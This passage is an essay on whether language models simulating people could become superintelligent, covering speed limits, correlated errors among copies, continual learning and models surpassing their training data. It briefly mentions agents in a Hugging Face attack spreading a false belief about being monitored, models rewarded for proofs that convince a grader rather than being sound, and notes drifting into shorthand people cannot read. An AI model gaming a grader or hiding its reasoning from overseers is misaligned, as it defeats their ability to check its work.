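The survey questions have no right answers, so a model could match all the engineer's opinions and still be unable to find the fault in her pump. Her interview wouldn't help much either. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words and were mostly about people's lives. An engineer's skill takes years to acquire and is hard to put into words, so the model would have to supply that skill itself.

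A better test would be to give the engineer and her simulation the same 20 faulty pumps to diagnose. If she finds 12 of the faults, a faithful simulation should find those 12 and miss the other eight, ideally for the same reasons she does. A model that found all 20 would be better than her at diagnosing pumps, but that would make it a less accurate simulation of her.

Only the model's ability would matter for the claim about superintelligence. The model wouldn't need to reproduce the engineer's mistakes, and one that combined her skill with everyone else's would suit Aaronson's purpose better than a faithful copy of her. So a low score for fidelity doesn't refute the claim, and a high score supports it only if the test measured ability.

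This way out works less well for Einstein. With pumps, someone can check whether the model found the fault. According to Aaronson, Einstein's special ability was knowing where to look before anybody could check. If developers can't test a simulation of him on discoveries that nobody has made yet, they have to rely entirely on its fidelity and trust that it chooses problems as he did. Ernest Davis's mediocre scientist of 1910 shows what could happen if the simulation were slightly wrong.

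### How fast a model thinks

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's speed is a bad guide to the speed of a model running on it, even though transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. To produce one token, the model has to multiply a long series of matrices, and each multiplication needs the result of the one before.

On Nvidia's A100, a chip that ticks 1.41 billion times a second, any such multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). One that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100. A typical model might have 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each, one after the other. That gives two limits for a single stream of text:

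shortest time per token = 200 × 4.5 microseconds = 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second

time per token with good use of the chip = 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second

Even at the first of these rates, the chip goes through more than a million clock cycles per token. Newer chips and different ways of dividing the work change the numbers, but the steps still have to happen in order.

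People speak at about three tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times as fast, within Amodei's range of 10 to 100. It could write as much in about 110 days as a person could say in ten years of nonstop talking.

The model doesn't necessarily do ten years of thinking in 110 days, because people do much of their thinking without words. Someone who considers a problem silently for an hour and then says one sentence has done more thinking than that sentence shows. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once. If the engineer finds a fault in a minute and the model needs 6,000 tokens to find it, they take equally long when the model writes 100 tokens a second. For some of the time, the model is also waiting for a program to run or a web page to load.

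The useful comparison is how long a model and a person each take to do the same job equally well. The ratio of these times will vary enormously from job to job. A model can summarize a long report in seconds, but its speed doesn't help on a problem it can't solve.

Running minds faster also means running fewer of them on the same chips. One commenter on LessWrong roughly estimated that the two million advanced Nvidia chips the industry expected to ship in 2024 could support around 46,500 people's worth of thought, at about 43 chips for each human equivalent. Set up for speed, the same chips might provide a fifth of that capacity, as about 74 minds thinking 125 times faster than a person. Nobody knows how many chips a human equivalent needs, so the totals are unreliable. But the trade-off is real, because a chip that produces each token as soon as possible leaves most of its capacity idle,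 as the two limits for the A100 show.

### What speed alone might do

Roger Dearnaley's essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* is about whether language models could improve themselves explosively. In reply, Vladimir Nesov argued that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to transform the world, because speed would be enough. Models already produce text faster than people talk, and physics allows them to run much faster. Nesov asked readers to imagine smart, immortal humans who think 10,000 times faster than we do, copy themselves whenever there is more to do, and share whatever each one learns.

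Dearnaley agrees that cheap, fast AI of human ability would transform the world, but he thinks that at any given level of intelligence, running more copies eventually exhausts the available resources, and running them faster is eventually limited by the time light takes to travel between atoms.

In a related exchange, a sceptic noted that each doubling of thinking time in chess adds about the same number of rating points, so returns diminish. He suspected that returns in the real world might be even worse, because a fast mind short of experimental data would spend most of its extra time on simulations.

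Logarithmic returns can still be large. Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 50 rating points. A player who thinks a thousand times faster gets about ten doublings, or 500 points, and under the usual rating formula a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%. The sceptic is right that the thousandth hour of thought adds far less than the first, but this may hardly matter against an opponent who has had only one hour.

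The reply to the sceptic was that fast AIs would make history happen faster, so diminishing returns would also arrive sooner. Science from 2110 may not be much more impressive than science from 2100, but either would be a shock if it arrived in 2031. Nesov added that fast AIs could discover in months better AI designs that human researchers might have needed decades to find, so any limit that depends on today's designs might not last.

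The argument assumes that the fast minds can do original research and keep doing it. Nesov's immortals also pool what they learn. Copies of a present-day language model can send one another messages, but they can't pass on a skill as easily as the word "pool" suggests.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

If a thousand people each guess the weight of an ox, their average is often closer to the true weight than nearly all the individual guesses, because the high and low guesses offset each other. A thousand copies of one model have all had the same training, so if one overestimates the weight, the others probably will too.

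The size of the effect depends on how much of the error they share. Give each judge an average squared error of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. If n judges average their answers, the squared error of the result is:

error of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n

The second part shrinks as judges join, because it comes from errors peculiar to each of them. The first part never shrinks.

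| Number of judges | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand or even a billion copies reduces error no more than averaging two independent judges. If the correlation is 0.9, any number of copies is equivalent to at most about 1.1 independent judges.

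Giving the copies different characters, as in Aaronson's community of Einstein, Austen and others, should lower the correlation but may not eliminate it. Park and colleagues found that simulated people vary less than real ones, and all of these characters would depend on what one model knows. If the model has a false belief about the strength of some alloy, the engineer, her rival and the inspector it simulates may all share that belief. Amodei suggests training groups of copies further for particular tasks. This would make them differ more in skill, but they would keep any errors they had inherited from the original model.

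Copies can also make many attempts at the same problem, and if someone can check the answers, only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is then 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and with 1,000 copies success is almost certain. Now suppose the model has a 2% chance on half of all problems and no chance on the other half. It still succeeds 1% of the time on average, but 100 copies solve only 43% of the problems. Even a million copies solve no more than half, because more attempts don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving.

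Copies are also good at dividing up work that needs little judgement, or at working on unrelated projects. A LessWrong commenter argued that they would have advantages over a human team because they could combine skills that no single person has, wouldn't pursue private agendas, and wouldn't get tired or lose focus. Some of this is fair, but copies that never disagree are less likely to notice that the whole team has misunderstood the problem.

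The July attack on Hugging Face may be an example. Many of the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI had switched on a check of their records, and having hundreds of agents didn't correct the mistake. They were reading each other's messages, so it may have spread between them instead of occurring to each separately.

### A person who lasts for years

Aaronson's Einstein has a thousand years to think and would be a very different physicist by the end. In *Too human to model* (2026), Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell show that even a few years are difficult to simulate. They imagine using language models to simulate 100 consumers who decide, over several years, whether to buy a new product. One consumer, Novy, loves new technology, and another, Stony, is set in his ways.

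In an ordinary simulation of this kind, each step represents a year and a simple rule determines who buys. Novy and Stony instead have conversations, which take minutes. If they talk only once a year, that one conversation has to represent everything that might have changed Stony's mind in that time. Simulating them talking as often as real acquaintances do takes a great deal of computation and produces mostly small talk. So the modellers limit the length of the conversation and tell the characters to discuss the product.

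The characters also forget unless somebody builds a memory for them, so without one Novy and Stony will have much the same conversation every year. Adding a memory creates another problem, because the modellers want Stony to stay recognizably Stony and also to change as a man might over ten years. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell describe the result of so much intervention as a move from modelling decisions towards "staging decisions". The modellers arrange the scenes as a director would, so what the simulation shows about Stony depends partly on their choices.

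This was a thought experiment, and the three wanted to explain societies rather than make discoveries. A simulated research group wouldn't have to resemble a real one as long as its results were correct. But it would have to remember those results and, by the end of the project, understand things it hadn't understood at the start.

### Whether a model can keep learning

Most of the models people use don't change as they work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers train a model, freeze its weights and then release it, and the released model learns nothing lasting from its conversations. It can use its context, the text available to it during a conversation, but it starts the next conversation fresh.

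Researchers call what is missing "continual learning". Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats it as a problem of managing the model's context, for example by having the model write notes and look them up later, or by giving it room for much more text.

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that this misses the point, because keeping track of information is different from building new knowledge. Playing millions of games against itself changed AlphaZero's weights, so it evaluates positions differently rather than just storing more games. Similarly, Byrnes says, no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between.

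Byrnes's argument starts with a program that learns to play an Atari video game. The program begins by pressing buttons at random and improves over a million rounds as a learning rule changes its weights. Suppose a language-style model is trained to predict the program's moves, and the model's weights are then frozen. The model may imitate a beginner or an expert very well. But to imitate the whole process of becoming an expert, it would have to reproduce inside its fixed network everything the learning rule did over those million rounds. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a long process leads is to run the learning rule itself, which makes the imitation unnecessary.

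He concludes that a model trained to imitate people can imitate an ordinary person as they are today, and perhaps as they would be after a month of studying some branch of mathematics. But in his view it can't imitate learning well enough to simulate somebody who spends years building a new field. If he is right, a language model could simulate the Einstein of January 1905 fairly well and still not become the Einstein of 1915, however fast it ran.

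Byrnes applied this to Amodei's country of geniuses. If someone sealed off a country of human geniuses for a hundred years, they would develop whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with fixed weights couldn't do this even with an enormous context, though he allows that they might match what the humans could do in a minute.

He proposed training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks as context and asking it difficult questions that the books don't answer. He predicted that it would fail, because each sentence in the books relates one unfamiliar idea to another, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before it has to produce a token. A person could read the later chapters after spending weeks on the early ones, but the model would read every page as a beginner.

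His most persistent critic replied that a model can get past the limit on layers by writing out its reasoning. When it works something out in its last layers and writes it down, its first layers can take the conclusion as input and build on it, which is largely why written reasoning helps. With reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations suited to how it processes text, and to try another when one doesn't work. Byrnes answered that such notes work no differently from a textbook, and textbooks already contain good explanations. If the best one ever written can't teach the model about eigenvectors in one reading, the model's own notes won't either.

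Neither side had run the experiment. Byrnes's picture is most convincing for a subject in which each idea depends on others that are equally new. The critic has a good point about most research, which relies heavily on existing knowledge and adds a little to it. AI research may be like this, in which case models could do much of it without learning anything as deep as linear algebra.

Another reader objected that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out models that do a day's expert work, since a programmer who spends eight hours on unfamiliar code has to learn how it fits together. Byrnes replied that an ordinary person would have to learn this, but someone who had read two billion lines of code would find nothing new in it. He may be right, but his reply makes his claim harder to test, because whenever a model succeeds at a long task, he can say the task didn't require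 real learning.

### Ways around the problem

Byrnes limited his argument to imitation, but current models also undergo reinforcement learning. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed this. One pointed out that a model keeps learning as long as its developers train it. The reader thought developers freeze models before release more for cost and convenience than because of a technical limit. Developers release new models every few months, and if each company had a copy that learned on the job, that copy would have to start again whenever the main model improved.

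Frequent new versions are a reasonable substitute for learning on the job if the model works at about human speed, but a worse one as it speeds up. At 100 times human speed, two months between versions is nearly 17 years of work, and at Aaronson's thousandfold speed it is about 167 years. Until the next version arrived, an Einstein simulated at that speed with fixed weights would have only his notes to preserve what he had learned.

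To improve the notes, *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training a model to write its own memories and documentation, then scoring it on how well it does later tasks with them. Some of the tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the model learns when to ignore them. Training should also penalize length, or the notes would outgrow the context window. The model might start writing in a dense shorthand that people couldn't read. The author hadn't tested the idea.

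Weights can also be changed without the usual slow training. Sakana AI has trained one network to read a document and immediately produce a small adjustment to another model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning either, because he thinks the new knowledge has to support further learning, and then more on top of that, as a person's does over a career.

Anthropic's researchers have sounded more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei as saying there is some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. Their company would benefit from such a solution.

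A solution might also work badly at first. One Astral Codex Ten reader imagined an AI that learns on the job but needs 100 times as many examples as a person. An employer would have to demonstrate a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and correct a bad habit 200 times before it changed. The reader thought nobody would put up with this, which is probably true in an office. But if a program can check the work, an AI that runs 100 times faster than a person could get through the extra examples in the same time, without anyone supervising it. Needing more examples would therefore do the least harm in programming and mathematics, and the most in work where each example takes a person's time or a week in a laboratory.

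### Many fast researchers

Like Pinker, Amodei expects slow experiments and a shortage of data to limit what intelligence can do, so he doesn't think a country of geniuses would solve everything within days. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are no use without planes. He adds that some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can, and that trials of new medicines have to follow the law. He thinks the geniuses would gradually find ways round many of these obstacles, for instance by developing tests on cells to replace tests on animals.

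He is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. If these discoveries are counted as half of progress and the rest continued at its present pace, biology would advance about 5.5 times as fast as it does now (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Progress would be faster if the new tools also sped up the rest of the field, and slower if laboratories couldn't keep up with them.

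Amodei gives several reasons for the tenfold figure. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the projects were small and poorly funded. Some discoveries came long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes.

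The evidence is suggestive, but each part has another explanation. Scientists who have made one discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. Small projects that failed do not appear in the history books. CRISPR, like special relativity in 1862, looks obvious now that we know which of many odd facts was worth pursuing.

Copies of a model would differ from the talented researchers in Amodei's estimate. A thousand human biologists have different training and hunches, so one of them may take an interest in a strange piece of bacterial DNA that the others ignore. A thousand copies with the same taste in problems might all ignore it. They could, however, read every paper on the subject. If no one person had read both of two related papers, the copies could discover the connection sooner. How much they added would depend on whether biology is short of new hunches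 or of people who have read enough.

The strongest disagreement with Amodei on this subject comes from Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), which accepts much of his essay but expects slower progress because human failings, institutions and laws hold things back more than he allows. Amodei himself mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight, which engineers had already made to work. More engineers thinking faster would have made little difference to how much people used either.

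## Whether a model can surpass the people it learned from

Amodei assumes that his geniuses will be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, but a language model learns first from text by people, very few of whom have won one. Some writers therefore expect models to level off near the ability of their best sources. Others answer that a model can already do better than everyone it learned from, at least in small ways.

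### The ceiling argument

Roger Dearnaley argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* that a model trained on more human text will produce human text more accurately, but won't start producing superhuman text. He imagines a model with enough computing power to simulate someone with an IQ of 1000, if such a number means anything. Given the opening of an average person's blog, this model would continue it as an average person would, though it would portray that person far better than any novelist or actor could. Nobody with an IQ of 1000, or even much over 200, wrote any of the training text, so next-token training never rewards the model for writing as such a person.

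Dearnaley allows one exception. People write encyclopedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many drafts and a lot of argument, and a large enough model might learn to write text of that quality in a single pass. He thinks this ability would be useful and impressive but would reach a limit.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human abilities, because predicting what someone will write may take abilities the writer doesn't have. His example was a list on the internet in which each line has the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer could make the list by multiplying primes, but a program would have to factor each product to predict the primes that follow.

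Suppose a line of the training text is "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer chose two primes and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds with a pencil. The model reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 first and has to predict 89. The obvious method, dividing by each prime in turn, takes 24 divisions to reach 89. A model that can't factor and guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of −ln(1/21), or 3.04, on that factor. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero. So training keeps rewarding better factoring long after the model can multiply as well as the writer.

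Factoring gets harder relative to multiplying as the primes get larger. If each prime has 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. If the writer had put the primes first, as in "89 × 97 = 8633", the model would only have to multiply.

Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it, though less dramatically. A scientist records an instrument's reading and a journalist reports an event, but a model has to predict the reading and the event. A lyricist can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict word by word as it goes. To predict people's mistakes, the model also has to know which mistakes each person makes. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays you so well that she makes your errors, which doesn't mean she is as error-prone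 as you are.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* responds to the same assumption, that a model can't surpass the people it learned from. One reader pointed out that the universe, as well as humans, shaped the text on the internet.

Yudkowsky also said that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans. These claims met more resistance. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that its examples support only a modest claim about what training rewards, not the title's bold claim about what GPTs are.

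Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on prediction could in principle produce a wildly superhuman system. But since no model is close to the best possible score, he thought the difficulty of the task was little evidence of what a model would learn. An example from the same discussion is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in a strong cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program trained on it would learn nothing about ciphers and win about a third of the time.

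Another reader noted that predicting sensory input, as human brains do, has no upper limit either, since some of what people see comes from particle accelerators. How a system allocates its limited resources matters more than whether its task has an upper limit. A model can reduce its loss more by learning how people argue or how pumps fail than by devoting much of its capacity to 600-digit products, which are rare and which it has no realistic chance of getting right.

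Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. The factoring example refutes that argument. Next-token training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but we can't infer from this how far past that level any real model will get.

### Thinking in order to predict, and thinking by predicting

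Christiano also asked whether a model would do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say, one step after another.

Christiano suggested comparing two ways for a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story and take that person's conclusion. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, then some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought each way was better in some respects. Direct prediction can use the great deal the model has learned about news that no person could put into words, while written reasoning lets the model use human reasoning, which is a good method.

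Dearnaley's ceiling is lower if most of a model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning, since a model that thinks by writing what an engineer would think is limited by how engineers think. If the model does its best thinking before it writes anything, the limit applies only to the characters it writes. Christiano expected models to do their best thinking before writing in the long run, but thought AI would transform the world well before then.

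Even a model with superhuman ability might not show it. Such a model could factor 8633 because the training text contains the factors. But if someone asks it for a cure that nobody has found, it will probably produce what people write about undiscovered cures. Beth Barnes made the same point about experiments that nobody has performed. Getting more than that requires changing how the model's answers are chosen or training it further.

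### Better than any one source

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. With 11 such judges it is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

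A model trained on what many people wrote can take a vote of this kind without anyone arranging it. If 60% of writers give the right answer to some question, a well-trained model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. Drawing at random from the model's probabilities is then like asking one writer chosen at random, which is no improvement. But most systems shift the odds towards the more probable tokens, using a setting called temperature. For a temperature T, the usual rule is:

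new probability of an answer = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the answers)

With only two possible answers, lowering the temperature has this effect on how often the model is right:

| Temperature | If 60% of writers are right | If 40% of writers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

At a low temperature, the model almost always gives the most common answer. This helps when the crowd is usually right but hurts when most people share a mistake.

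*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on chess. The researchers trained three small models, each with 50 million weights, to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The records included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against a chess program set to three known strengths. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

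At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, the models didn't surpass their sources, as expected mathematically, because a plain average of several players' choices can't be better than the best of those players.

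Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how weak players lose. These players play sensibly for a while and then blunder, but they blunder in different places, so the sensible move in any given position is often the most common one. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions, which are probably the ones that decide games.

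The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is much like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 differ by more than random mistakes. The stronger players may share the same gaps in understanding, and a vote can't correct errors that nearly all the voters make. The game records were consistent with this explanation, since players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. But those positions were mostly near the start or end of a game, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing only the variety of moves.

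Zhang and colleagues warned readers who worry about superintelligence that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Running a model at a low temperature works like a vote, which removes rare insights along with mistakes. For example, when Einstein published special relativity in 1905, almost no other physicist would have written it down, so a model trained on physicists' writings and run at a low temperature would have left it out.

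### The lawyer, the plumber and the missing connection

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes two further ways for a model to surpass its sources. The researchers took a network of real facts and gave everything in it fictional names, so that the models couldn't have learned any of the facts beforehand. They then created artificial experts who each knew part of the network and had false beliefs about the rest, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

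When the experts' mistakes were random, a vote among 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts let the model get more than 80% of the questions right. Because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, the correct one could be the most common without a majority.

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, though. A model can still do well if those who know a subject write about it more than others do. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of plumbing questions, and a plumber is right about 90% of plumbing and 30% of law. On an even mixture of the two, each is right 60% of the time. If each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text's proportions is right more often than either:

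0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The model's sampling temperature does not need to change. If both experts wrote equally about both subjects, the model would be right 60% of the time and gain nothing. Abreu and colleagues prove more generally that, with two experts, the model gains only if the experts tend to write more about what they know better. In their experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

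This probably explains much of why chatbots seem superhuman. Few people can talk competently about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, but the model has learned from people who know each subject. It also matters for Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a model could outscore every individual on a test covering all subjects and still score lower than a specialist in each one.

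Finding something that no source knew is harder. Suppose one expert knows in which town a composer was born, and another knows which river flows through that town. Neither can say which river flows through the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on single facts of this kind and up to 80,000 examples of facts that a single expert could combine. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 34% of questions that required facts from two different experts. Guessing based on which names go together scored 20%. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

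The model did much better, at over 60%, when it could write down the intermediate answer. Once it had written the name of the town, it only needed to recall a fact that some expert knew. So a model can contain both facts needed for a discovery and still fail to connect them, and writing out its reasoning makes it easier to connect them.

The experiment used small models and artificial facts, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. The model was also given its questions, whereas in research someone has to suspect that the composer and the river are connected before asking. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which means learning an ability that no source had any part of.

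### Asking what a greater mind would do

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, about the argument that a model can't surpass the people it learned from. Sutskever rejected it. He said that if a model is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but the model may be able to extrapolate from real people to how that person would behave.

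When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict people's words well, a model has to learn what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ways of working. It could then combine these in a new person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

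Dearnaley thinks a model could extrapolate beyond the people it learned from, but more easily in some respects than in others. A more intelligent person solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and has a larger vocabulary and more skills. A model could probably extrapolate all of this from the difference between ordinary people and clever ones. It is harder to predict how someone would solve problems that no one in the training text could solve. It is harder still to predict what these abilities would lead to in combination, or what someone who had grown up among equally intelligent teachers and colleagues would know. He guesses that a model trained on people with IQs of up to about 160 might extrapolate to 180, perhaps to 200, and on a generous assumption to 240.

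These numbers are guesses, and IQ is a poor scale here because it ranks people against one another. But the distinction is useful because it marks where extrapolation may turn into storytelling. Novelists and screenwriters have also tried to write people cleverer than themselves, and Dearnaley finds nearly all the geniuses in films unrealistic. If Greenblatt's account of prompts is right, a model asked to write as the wisest person who ever lived would continue the text mainly as novelists, advertisers and preachers do.

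Someone could test Sutskever's proposal with chess by training a model only on games by players rated up to 1300, with each player's rating at the top of the game, and then asking it for a game by a player rated 1800. Zhang and colleagues left the ratings out. If the model had learned what makes a player stronger, its moves should improve more than they do when the temperature is lowered. If it had learned only how games labelled with high ratings look, it might play fashionable openings and then blunder.

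In a later interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever was less confident about how far models can go beyond their training, saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, but goes on to have a worse career than a student who also did well after practising for only 100 hours. Sutskever didn't withdraw his earlier proposal, but it depends on models generalizing well.

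Dearnaley considers using the extrapolated minds as authors. Simulated people with an IQ of 240 would write a new internet, and developers would train the next model on it. He assumes that a mind 2.4 times as intelligent takes at least 2.4 times as much computing to simulate, and that the larger model needs 2.4 times as much text to learn from. Writing that text would then take at least 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8, times as much computing as simulating the writing of the first internet, which developers got almost for free. Each further step that multiplies intelligence by k would multiply the computing by at least k². Some of the simulated scientists' papers would also report experiments, which somebody would have to perform.

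A reader objected that Dearnaley assumed developers can improve a model only by giving it more text of the same kind, written by someone cleverer. In many fields, recognizing a good answer is much easier than producing one.

### Rewarding whatever passes the check

Reinforcement learning uses this difference. When DeepSeek trained its model on mathematics problems, it rewarded correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way.

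Suppose 99 people in 100 get a problem wrong in the same way and one gets it right. A model that has learned from them gives the right answer a probability of 1%. At a low temperature, it will nearly always give the wrong answer, as would a majority vote. But if the model tries the problem many times and a program checks each attempt, training can make the correct attempts more probable, until the model gets such problems right most of the time.

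The same process can take a model beyond its training text. A model that has become reliable on one set of problems will sometimes solve slightly harder ones, and it then learns from those successes. After enough rounds, it may solve problems that aren't solved in any text it has read.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start with. If a model solves a problem one time in 100, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16). If it succeeds one time in 10,000, only about one group in 600 contains a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Reinforcement learning removes the limit set by human examples, but a problem far beyond the model's present ability may still be out of reach until it has solved easier ones. Training on human text makes the first successes much more likely than they would be if the model started by producing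 random symbols.

In a postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley concedes much of this. He thinks models could become far superhuman in mathematics, simulated physical tasks and perhaps programming, where a computer can judge answers quickly and with few resources. He doubts that the method will extend to all of science and engineering. He suggests that the world might have mathematicians with an IQ of 1000 long before it has scientists of the same ability, because checking that research is correct and valuable takes much longer.

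Mathematics suits the method well because programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may state a theorem that is true for an uninteresting reason, and the model may use that reason to prove it.

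Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and only a reader who understands the subject can check them. A long, fluent proof may contain a mistake that takes an expert weeks to find. If another model does the grading, training may reward arguments that convince the grader, whether or not they are sound. Grading only the final answer can reward a model for reaching the right number by bad reasoning. So a claim that a model has proved something new is strongest when a proof checker has accepted the proof and people have examined the statement, though neither check shows that the theorem was worth proving.

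Sutskever also thinks success on tests may not carry over to other work. He told Patel that companies choose many of their training tasks and tend to take inspiration from the tests they want their models to pass. He described a model that fixes one bug in a program and introduces a second. When the user complains, it fixes the second and brings back the first. A model might therefore be better than nearly everyone at competitive programming and still be exasperating to work with. Models may surpass people on problems like those in training but remain limited on related ones.

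### Whether the result still simulates anyone

In chess, a model can move away from simulating people as it gets better. At a temperature of 1, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 plays roughly as they do, blunders included. At a low temperature it plays better but no longer like any of them, since real players rated 1000 do blunder. Its play could be described as that of a weak player on an unusually careful day, except that none of the players it learned from are that careful every day.

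The same is true of the engineer. If developers reward the language model for designs that work in a good computer simulation of the pump, it need not miss the faults that she would miss. It may still write in her voice, complain about the supplier and call the client at the end. Her character would then affect only the style of the response, while the quality of the repair would come from training on designs that work.

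A trained reasoner may still use some human methods. Christiano's question about how much of a model's useful thinking consists of steps that people use, such as trying a simple case or checking the units, applies to it as well as to a base model. Those steps work, so reinforcement learning is likely to keep them. The model would then be using human methods without simulating any particular human, just as a pupil can do long division without imitating the teacher who taught it. But the reward does not favour human methods over shorter or stranger ones that earn the same reward.

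This is a different route to superintelligence from the one in Aaronson's argument. A model trained against a checker doesn't need to simulate Einstein, and it can improve past the point where Einstein would have stopped. But this training only works where answers can be checked, and Aaronson chose Einstein for his ability to know where to look before anyone could check.

Sutskever's explanation of reinforcement learning shows why that ability is difficult to train. In the simplest method, the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until the solution has a score. Researchers would like to add a value function, which estimates how well things are going along the way. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training faster, though he thinks developers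 could get the same results more slowly without them.

In physics, "more slowly" could mean decades. Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, and the eclipse test of his theory came in 1919. A model could learn to judge early which problems are promising from what physicists have written, but then it would be imitating them, and Dearnaley's ceiling would apply again. To learn this from results, the model would have to choose problems a great many times, and each choice might take 12 years to score.
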